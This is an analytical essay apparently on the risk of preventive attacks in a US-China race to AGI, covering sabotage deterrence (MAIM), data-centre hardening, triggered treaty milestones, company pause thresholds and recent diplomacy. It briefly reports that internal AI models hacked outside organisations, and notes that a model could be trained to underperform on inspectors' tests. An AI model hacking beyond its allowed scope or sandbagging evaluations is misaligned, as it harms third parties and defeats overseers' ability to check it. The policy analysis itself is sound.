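The danger of preventive war is greater if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. It is greatest if they also think these changes will come quickly and that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

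**The effectiveness of an attack.** An attack is tempting only if it would stop or slow the rival's decline. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In reply to doubts of this kind, Delaney argues that computing power is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. Both could be right, because an attacker might be able to interrupt today's largest training runs by hitting a few sites but not be able to stop the leading state from moving the work elsewhere.

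An attacker has to weigh the risk of retaliation and escalation as well as the resources an attack would use. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to take that possibility seriously even if it thought it unlikely. Cyberattacks are routine, but states regard missile strikes on another country's civilian data centres as far outside normal competition. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States.

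**Whether conflict looks inevitable**  A government that expects to fight its rival eventually has less to lose by fighting now. Burdette and Demelash count excessive coercive demands as conflict too, which matters because the rival in the bargaining model fears worse terms rather than invasion. A war over Taiwan could make this expectation irrelevant, because the United States and China would then have reasons to attack each other's AI industries that had nothing to do with a future shift in power.

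The framework helps explain why the overall probability of an attack might be low, since the attacker has to expect a large shift, fear what a hostile rival will do with it, believe that force would work, and believe that it could bear the consequences. If each of these four conditions had an even chance of holding, and they were independent, all four would hold only about 6% of the time. They are probably not independent, since a leader who thinks AGI will decide everything will also accept worse consequences to stop it.

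Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, and the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion. This is possibly because a state with AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess. The state with AGI may also have better weapons, and its rival's less advanced programme may be easier to stop. If so, the leading state could be the more likely attacker, and a rival close to catching up would be most at risk.

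Delaney's estimates sound much more alarming. Delaney sees about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China causes such a delay and the United States does not back down.

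The two assessments disagree less than they appear to, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, while Burdette and Demelash estimate the risk of war. Still, a 17% chance of an unresolved confrontation between nuclear powers is hard to call low. These are one person's estimates, and Delaney notes that they depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

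### What leaders believe about AGI

In both assessments, the risk depends on what governments think AGI will do, which makes advising them difficult. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that explaining the power of advanced AI to policymakers could make them more willing to attack. But if they are kept ignorant, they might panic when they find out.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the Two Moonshots exercise, which put participants in this position. RAND ran it six times. Participants advised the American president after intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted government support.

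Much of the participants' disagreement about policy came from their judgments about whether either claim was technically believable. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

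We can't learn from an exercise how often real leaders would choose to attack, especially from only six runs. The results do suggest that the same intelligence report could lead one government towards confrontation and another towards negotiation. The participants' demand for speed is also worrying, because the procedures they wanted to skip might catch a false alarm.

Mueller advises the leading state to avoid overselling AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. The American government could follow this advice, but it has fairly little influence over how AGI is portrayed. AI companies have strong reasons to tell investors how transformative their products will be, and Chinese officials can read what they say.

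### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical destruction of AI infrastructure. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and staying competitive in AI.

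"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival would feel threatened whether the project went well or badly. If the leading state lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, the rival would be at its mercy. The rival would therefore act to stop the project, and the leading state, expecting this, would not attempt it. As in Debs and Monteiro's account of visible projects, if the threat works, the rival never has to carry it out. The rival also doesn't need to trust a promise of restraint, because it can enforce restraint itself.

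The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back, and those weapons reach their targets. Nuclear weapons also stay under their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks a clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and may lack the other three.

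A commenter on their essay, apparently one of MAIM's authors, proposes drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The commenter argues that such a project would probably take months, so other states could notice and disrupt it. But a company can approach full automation in small steps, as Anthropic has been doing, and a foreign government would struggle to say when that became intolerable.

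Delaney offers two answers to this objection. The first is that a vague line can still deter, as it does when Russia can't be sure what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. The second is that a rival could show where its line is by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate before larger ones. Such warnings might work between governments that read each other's signals well, but a fast intelligence explosion may leave little time for a series of them, and the leading state might not recognise a covert attack as a warning.

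MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a red line that the other side knows about and a credible commitment to respond. Credibility is a problem because a missile strike would risk retaliation from a nuclear power, so the leading state might reasonably think that a rival threatening one was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" and not acting on them.

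Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the harshest criticism of the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. They warn that it could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in a crisis. Each side would watch the other's research with near paranoia, unable to tell when the moment of danger had arrived. If the leading state reached superintelligence before the rival attacked, it might be able to block the attack, so the rival would have to act early and on weak evidence.

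Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War balance depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's forces in a first strike, while MAIM requires each side to remain able to strike first at the other's AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while another turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it makes sense to stabilise those threats. This is a fair answer to critics who treat MAIM as a choice between sabotage and peace. It is less convincing if most governments would not attack, as Burdette and Demelash believe.

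### Should data centres be easy to attack?

MAIM works only while sabotage is effective. Another comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts that sabotage won't stay effective by default, and suggests that states deliberately stay vulnerable by keeping their chips in a few places, being open about how they use them, and not protecting them too well. Delaney adds that people who favour MAIM might want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity.

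Most of MAIM's critics at RAND want the opposite. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no attack on a few sites could stop AGI development. In the calculation above, these measures reduce both an attack's chance of success and the delay it would cause. An attack with a 10% chance of causing a one-month delay is worth less than 0.003 of a year's payout, which would justify almost no risk of war.

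But making sabotage harder doesn't make the rival less afraid of the shift. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that could have gained six months with a cyberattack might then have to choose between bombing and giving in.

Hardening also takes time, which creates a small commitment problem of its own. A rival that can disrupt the leading state's research this year but not in two years is in the same position as any declining state, and it may act while it still can. The comment defending deliberate vulnerability suggests that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre during construction. Hardening is therefore safest if it is done before anyone thinks an intelligence explosion is close.

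### If both states can sabotage

MAIM's defenders assume that a state would hold back its sabotage as long as the other side behaved. Root models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games and gets a bleaker result. In the simplest game, a prisoner's dilemma played once, both states sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

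To see how this can happen, suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Wonder weapons make coming second worse. The possibility of a preemptive strike means that a country can't safely wait to see whether the other intends to cooperate. Repetition normally makes cooperation easier, but it might not here if one breakthrough could leave the loser unable to punish cheating.

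If Root's basic game is right, deterrence by sabotage has a flaw that clearer red lines wouldn't fix. A threat deters only if the other side can avoid the punishment by complying. A rival that gains from sabotage in every case can't credibly promise to stop when the leading state pauses, so the leading state has little reason to pause. MAIM therefore needs the downsides of sabotage to be large enough that states use it only against a serious bid for dominance, but not so large that they wouldn't use it then.

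With the payoffs above, the prisoner's dilemma would end if each act of sabotage reduced the payoff of the country carrying it out by between 1 and 2. Attacking a cooperative country would then yield less than the 3 from cooperating, and retaliating against a saboteur would yield less than the 0 from not retaliating. The threat to retaliate would therefore not be credible unless tolerating a bid for dominance led to larger losses. MAIM's supporters expect such losses, but sceptics about AGI's military value doubt them.

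### Discouraging an attack

Mueller sorts the ways to avert preventive attacks into denial, punishment and reassurance, each of which changes a different part of the rival's calculation.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, through active defences, concealment, stronger protection and spare capacity. The leading state pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and some of it slows AI research. An attacker can also target whatever remains unprotected, including the people who do the work. Mueller adds that denial works only if attacks aren't too cheap. In the running example, a 1% chance of a one-year delay is worth 0.0032 of a year's payout, so a rival would try any safe and deniable attack that cost less than that.

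Debs and Monteiro's model implies another drawback to concealment. Hiding a data centre makes it harder to hit, but it also makes the rival less sure what the leading state is doing, and a frightened rival may attack the sites it can see.

Punishment may be cheaper, since the United States and China already maintain large armed forces, but it is hard to make the threat both believable and large enough. Retaliating only against the attacker's own AI industry might not be enough, because a state that is losing the race may be happy to see both programmes damaged. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. A much worse threat, such as a nuclear response, isn't believable for a small attack that kills nobody. Explicit red lines make a threat clearer, but the rival can also use them to work out how far it can safely go.

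The leading state must also be able to identify an attacker in order to punish it. A country could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might hope to hide a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. If the leading state had only a 10% chance of identifying the attacker, it would have to threaten ten times the loss to deter an attack as strongly as if identification were certain. The problem is smaller, though still present, because the attacks that are easiest to hide tend to do less damage.

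Reassurance makes peace more attractive. The leading state could share technology, let foreigners see more of its work or leave some of its infrastructure exposed to attack. Mueller is cautious about all three. Rivals notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, so a state that has raced hard won't change its reputation quickly. Leaving infrastructure exposed reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter, and American AI belongs mostly to private companies that may not agree to the risk. The best rewards continue as long as the rival behaves well, because both sides then have something to lose.

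The strategies conflict with each other. The leading state can't maximise both its protection and its vulnerability, and sharing technology improves the rival's ability to attack. The forces needed for retaliation may also frighten the rival. Mueller therefore favours measures with few side effects of this kind, such as resilience and better tracing of covert attacks. Neither threatens anyone, though companies may resist paying for resilience if they don't see the need.

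### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which combines many of these measures and gives up the threat of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather much better intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr considers this protection the most important element, and admits that the promises alone wouldn't be enough because the two countries trust each other too little.

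The proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. Chinese experts also mostly seem to see the competition as a long contest in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model.

Gradual change would give governments more time to correct mistakes, but it wouldn't by itself remove the preventive motive, because a sufficiently patient rival will fight over a large shift even if it is slow. The recent acceleration at Anthropic also makes a slow transition somewhat less likely than it seemed. Mazarr accepts that everything could change if one clear threshold emerged, and fully automated AI research is an obvious candidate for that threshold.

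Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a similar strategy that doesn't depend on how AGI arrives. They want the United States to make sure it can survive the transition, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slow it down. Besides protecting its AI industry, the country would develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared.

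They wrote this advice for the United States, but a rival could use it as an alternative to sabotage, attack, theft and racing. It could take the precautions that Fearon describes for nuclear forces and their command systems, and protect its power grid. If these defences cut the expected rise in the leading state's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.2, the rival would lose 0.16 a year by waiting, less than the 0.2 that a war would destroy, so it would have no reason to start one. But such defences can take years to build, so they would help most if the rival started well before the leading state automated its research.

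## Agreements that take effect when an AI research milestone is reached

The leading state and its rival could also sign a triggered agreement in advance, with the main obligations beginning only when AI research passes a defined milestone. Neither government gives up much when it signs, so this may be easier to negotiate than an immediate halt, though the trigger could alarm an already frightened rival. Published proposals leave open most of the details that negotiators would have to settle.

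### The parts of a triggered agreement

Suppose the United States and China signed this invented clause:

*When joint inspectors find that AI systems do more than half of the research at any company in either country, they will declare the milestone reached. Within seven days, both governments will stop all large training runs for six months. If either fails to stop, the other may resume.*

The clause defines the milestone and specifies who measures it, who declares it reached, what each side must then do, how quickly and for how long, and what follows a breach. The two governments could disagree about any of these.

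Deciding who can declare that research has passed the milestone is especially difficult. If both governments have to agree, the leading state can block the declaration. If either can declare it alone, the rival can halt the leading state's research whenever it likes. Leaving the decision to inspectors avoids both problems, but two superpowers would then have to let an outside body order them to stop.

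The rival would also want a halt that is hard to reverse, perhaps with chips disabled or moved abroad. But if both states halt equally, the leading state stays ahead, so the rival might also ask for compensation, such as a share of the revenue from existing models.

An agreement's deadlines have to suit the pace of research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a state five days to answer a complaint, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's council then orders an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. Even if the council decided instantly, inspectors could wait six days for access. If AI had made research ten times as fast, a company could do in those six days what used to take two months.

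The agreement also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that broad restrictions give up the benefits of AI along with the risks, so under most proposals they are expected to be lifted eventually. The paper assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, while some states outside the agreement keep a smaller ability to develop frontier AI. Those states could catch up during a long pause. MIRI's researchers think the next closest country would probably take a couple of years to catch up with the United States and China, so a pause by those two alone might be worth little after that.

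### Choosing a milestone

A useful milestone comes early enough to leave time to act, is hard to fake, and relates to automated research. The table gives rough judgements of four candidates.

| Milestone | How early it comes | How well outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Very early | Fairly well for large sites |
| Performance on research tasks | Early | Well if they can test unreleased models |
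| Share of research done by AI | Depends on the share chosen | Badly without company records |
| Measured speed-up | Late | Partly, from released models |

Most proposals measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform during training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several. Bilge's proposal would let only an international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil's would require an international consortium for training above 10²⁴. But training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an agreement triggered at 10²³ or 10²⁴ would take effect on the day it was signed.

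A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now will be as good as one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

Training is also only part of what matters for automated research, because a company that has trained a capable model gets more research done by running thousands of copies of it. Inspectors could instead track how much computing power a company uses to run AI on its own research, but they would need access to the data centre.

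An agreement could use a model's performance on research tasks as its milestone. A developer can test a model before putting it to work, so a test could give warning before automation happens. But the developer could hide its best model from inspectors or train it to do badly, and good results on small experiments don't prove that a model can run a large research programme.

An agreement triggered by a research milestone could borrow the testing arrangement in MIRI's draft treaty. Under that arrangement, an international technical body would test models at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. It could give governments a summary of the results without giving them access to each other's models. MIRI proposes using the results to adjust the treaty's limits, but the same body could also test for a milestone.

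**The share of research done by AI** is the closest measure of automation. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research, about 26% in August, kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass half in February 2027. Inspectors who visited every six months could find 26% on one visit and more than half on the next, so they would need to measure it much more often.

The number also depends on what counts as a task and who grades it. A company could lower AI's share by counting human work in smaller pieces. Vaguer wording would be worse. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's leaders think AI may do a "significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028. If a treaty used that phrase as a milestone, states would disagree about whether 20% was significant.

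Researchers can measure how much AI has sped up AI research only after the speed-up has happened, and then only roughly. If the milestone were a twofold speed-up, the leading state could cite METR's best estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, to argue that it hadn't been reached, while the rival could cite the top of METR's range, 2.8, to argue that it had. Waiting until METR's whole range was above 2 would avoid some false alarms, but by then the speed-up might be much larger.

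Governments could combine these measures by using computing power to decide which companies must admit inspectors, then basing any halt on what the inspectors found about research skill and automation. Some of the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* already set two or three thresholds with stricter rules at each, but base them on computing power or risk.

### Published proposals

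Few published proposals describe triggered agreements between states, and the most relevant ones don't set a specific level of automated AI research as the trigger.

The most developed proposal is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends. States would regulate AI development above a computing threshold, and a network of public AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' information security and management. The institutes could order a pause if they found the risks unacceptable. Current models and specialised systems, such as those for climate modelling, could continue largely as before.

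Under this proposal, public institutes that don't depend on AI companies would do the measuring and declare when the milestone has been reached. But the milestone is a judgement about risk, which is harder to check than a count of chips. One version would let companies continue if they could show that the chance of losing control was below about 0.002% a year, a standard taken from nuclear reactors. Nobody can measure the risk from a new kind of AI that precisely, so the institutes would have to rely on their own judgement. A government that disliked their conclusion could easily accuse them of bias.

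The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a more modest suggestion in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It wants the two countries to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require them to slow development, starting with a narrow definition and expanding it later. The quoted phrase comes from a post by Chinese state television, which said that talks should distinguish such threats from mere technological competition.

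That distinction would be hard to draw. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, while China complains that American chip controls are meant to hold it back. Each side could call its own complaint a matter of security and the other's a matter of competition. The think tank also suggests that a regular working group explore a Chinese idea for joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The think tank does not specify what slowing down would involve.

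### A treaty that binds from the start

The restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would begin as soon as it takes effect, not when AI research reaches a milestone. States would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor training above 10²², and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. The United States and China would be the first members of the council overseeing the treaty.

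The draft treaty gives several reasons not to delay a pause. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a pause triggered later might come too late. In the meantime, AI chips will spread, and governments may build secret data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which takes more intrusive inspections.

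The last of these is a serious objection to triggered agreements. If AI already does half the research when the agreement takes effect, stopping new training runs won't prevent those systems from being used to find better algorithms. The same problem is beginning to affect the draft treaty. MIRI's researchers wrote it in 2025, hoping to stop development before AI could automate research, and companies have since automated part of that research.

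They also propose introducing the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust. The later stages depend on political will rather than a research milestone, so AI could advance a long way while the treaty stayed at an early stage.

Article XII covers what happens if someone breaks the rules. A state may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that another state or group is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The main conditions are:

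- Outside emergencies, states try other measures first, such as sanctions.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and can't be a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
- The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, as soon as security permits.
- Other parties to the treaty don't treat the action as provocation or retaliate, provided it meets the conditions.
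- The council reviews the action.

The attacker wouldn't have to prove intent, because the treaty presumes that unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

Article XII resembles MAIM but adds a written threshold and an obligation to stop. This partly answers the complaint that nobody would know what provokes sabotage under MAIM, but "credible evidence" is still vague. A state that would lose little by attacking might act on a slight suspicion, as in the earlier model with hidden projects, and would have an obvious reason to call weak evidence credible.

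The ban on retaliation has its own commitment problem, because a government could easily sign it and then find it very hard to keep after missiles had hit its data centres. The council might not help much either, because it needs consensus to act. The United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, or a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

A state may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. Even then, other states could still attack it under Article XII if it tried to develop superintelligence. The draft also suggests that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would make withdrawal less tempting, but both would have to trust that nobody could trigger the switches by mistake or hack them.

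### The companies' own thresholds

The nearest working examples are rules that AI companies set for themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI set its highest threshold for self-improving AI as the ability to produce a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. It said it would halt further development at that level until it had worked out suitable safeguards.

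Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace, is lower. The company itself decides whether it has reached that threshold, and Cotra already interprets the evidence differently. Two governments could easily disagree in the same way about whether a treaty milestone had been reached.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found a similar view across the American industry, whose leaders increasingly think that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk going first.

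Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing its promise is reasonable, but the timing is discouraging for triggered agreements. Anthropic made the promise when automated research looked distant and withdrew it about six months before Claude led a quarter of the company's research. A government could likewise sign a triggered agreement because the milestone seemed far away, then leave when it came close. A treaty would at least bind the government's main competitor too, so the government would not have Anthropic's reason for leaving.

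AI companies can pause training quickly when they want to. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside organisations. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. But each company decided for itself when to pause and when it was safe to resume.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers are asking for preparation, not for a slowdown now. The letter doesn't say how the pacing would work, and Fortune (2026) calls its language slightly vague.

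The American government has already made companies hold models back. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those controls restricted access to finished models. To enforce a halt on automated research, the government would also need to control models that companies use only internally.

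### Where American and Chinese diplomacy stands

The American and Chinese governments held no official AI dialogue between May 2024 and May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, he is objecting only to pausing alone, and a triggered agreement with good inspections would answer that objection. But he may simply not want a pause.

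Xi visited the White House on 24 September. In the official Chinese account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says that the two countries can continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. The White House published its own fact sheet the next day. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

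Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. This is harder in the United States because much of the senior leadership changes with each administration.

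Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report, states that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their overall relationship.

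Bessent described a more specific result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report doesn't mention this understanding, though it fits Xi's general point about human control.

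The understanding could reduce the risk of accidental war if both sides keep to it. But it doesn't limit research, so it would do little to reassure a rival that expects to be much weaker in two years. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead, and three days before the summit his government had moved to tighten limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

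According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work. Neither Xinhua's report nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's remarks mentions whether the AI dialogue had met by its November deadline. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

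## Whether a trigger lowers or raises the risk of attack and defection

If the United States and China signed a triggered agreement, each day the trigger did not fire would give the rival some reason to think that automated AI research was still some way off. If the trigger fired, the rival would suddenly lose that reassurance. The agreement could therefore prevent an attack or provoke one, depending on how suspicious the rival already was and what the two governments had agreed to do once the trigger fired.

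### An illustration

The numbers in this example are made up. War destroys d = 0.2 of the stakes, and automated research would raise the leading state's chance of winning by Δ = 0.5, so the rival attacks when the probability q it assigns to this shift exceeds 0.5. Suppose q becomes 0.9 if the trigger fires and 0.05 if it doesn't.

The rival can't expect the trigger to make it more suspicious on average, so its starting belief determines how often it should expect the trigger to fire. If its belief would rise to 0.9 when the trigger fires and fall to 0.05 when it doesn't, a rival that starts at 0.6 should expect the trigger to fire in about 65% of cases, because 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.05 is roughly 0.6. A rival that starts at 0.3 should expect it to fire in about 29% of cases.

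| Rival's starting belief | Attacks without a trigger | Attacks with a trigger | Attacks with a trigger and a large enough pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 65% | none |
| 0.3 | none | 29% | none |

Without the trigger, a suspicious rival attacks at once, and in 40% of cases it attacks a state that was not about to become stronger. The trigger reduces these mistaken attacks to about 6% of cases. But if the rival initially puts the probability that the state is about to become stronger at 0.3, the trigger causes all of the attacks.

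The rival is better off with the trigger in both cases, because it can attack when it has good reason to and hold back otherwise. The leading state benefits from a bare trigger only if the rival is already close to attacking, which is a bad time to start negotiating. But the leading state has a reason to sign earlier if it expects the rival's suspicion to grow anyway. In the earlier example, one leaked memo raised a rival's suspicion from 0.3 to 0.72.

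Better information can cause a war, even though many theories attribute war to uncertainty. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy, and they were soon at war. If two states would fight even when they knew everything about each other, learning more brings the war closer. With Δ = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the leading state and its rival would fight even with complete information, unless they can reduce Δ.

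### How much a pause has to achieve

After the trigger fires, q is 0.9, and the rival attacks if 0.9 × Δ × 0.8 is greater than 0.2, where Δ is the leading state's expected rise. A pause therefore prevents the attack only if it cuts Δ from 0.5 to below about 0.28, which means the leading state would have to give up at least 44% of that rise.

A six-month pause that only postpones the same rise doesn't reduce Δ. Δ falls only if the rival uses the time to catch up or build defences, or if the leading state accepts limits that outlast the pause. Postponement can still allow time for talks, because a rival that will be able to attack just as effectively in six months loses little by waiting.

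The rival also has to believe the pause is real. Suppose a genuine pause would cut Δ to 0.2, while a fake one would leave it at 0.5. The rival holds back only if it is at least 74% sure the pause is genuine. If a genuine pause would cut Δ to zero, the rival would need to be only 44% sure. Deeper cuts in Δ can therefore make up for weaker inspections, although the leading state gives up more.

None of this does much to prevent sabotage that does little damage. For an attack that destroys only 1% of the stakes, the threshold for q is about 0.02, so a rival might attack at a q of 0.05 even though the trigger had not fired. As before, this overstates the danger, because sabotage rarely stops a shift permanently. But a triggered agreement is better suited to preventing missile strikes than cyberattacks.

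### The trigger has to fire in time

The example's most important assumption is that the trigger fires while the rival can still act. If it fires after the leading state has learned to block an attack, the rival gains nothing by waiting, and a rival that foresees this may attack before the trigger fires.

The rival that starts at 0.6 still prefers to wait for the trigger as long as fewer than about 61% of firings come too late for an attack to work. A rival that starts at 0.8 attacks immediately if it expects more than 15% of firings to come too late. So a trigger that sometimes fires too late can fail before it ever fires, because the most frightened rivals won't wait for it.

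The example also treats the leading state's behaviour as fixed, although the agreement would give that state reasons to speed up, hide or stop its research. It assumes that the states are patient, that a war would settle the contest permanently, and that the rival keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war.

It also gives both rivals the same beliefs after the trigger, but a single real test would not. If a test caught 90% of real shifts and gave a false alarm in 5% of other cases, the rival that initially put the probability of a shift at 0.6 would attack in 56% of cases, and the one that put it at 0.3 would attack in about 31%. The trigger would still make the more suspicious rival less likely to attack and the more trusting one more likely to.

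### Is silence reassuring?

Supporters of a trigger can argue that it helps most when it has not been tripped. A government without a trigger has to interpret satellite photographs, rumours and company announcements, and may attack if it misreads them. This fits Sarah Kreps's argument, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that ambiguity leads rival states to miscalculate.

A negative test may also deserve more trust than a positive one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, an AI system that can answer questions about biology may be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. By the same reasoning, an AI system that can't complete small research projects almost certainly can't run a laboratory.

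However, a trigger that hasn't fired is reassuring only if it would have fired had there been something to find. If the leading state can keep its best model away from the inspectors, q may stay near 0.3 however long the trigger goes without firing. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe. A clean result also goes out of date. AI's share of a company's research can rise from 1% to 26% in six months, so a test from last spring is weak evidence about this autumn.

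*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests dealing with secrecy first. If the major powers started tracking the location of all AI chips now, any of them would find it much harder to build a secret data centre later. Countries that had agreed early to avoid secrecy would then have better grounds for trusting a trigger that had not gone off.

### Announcing the last chance to strike

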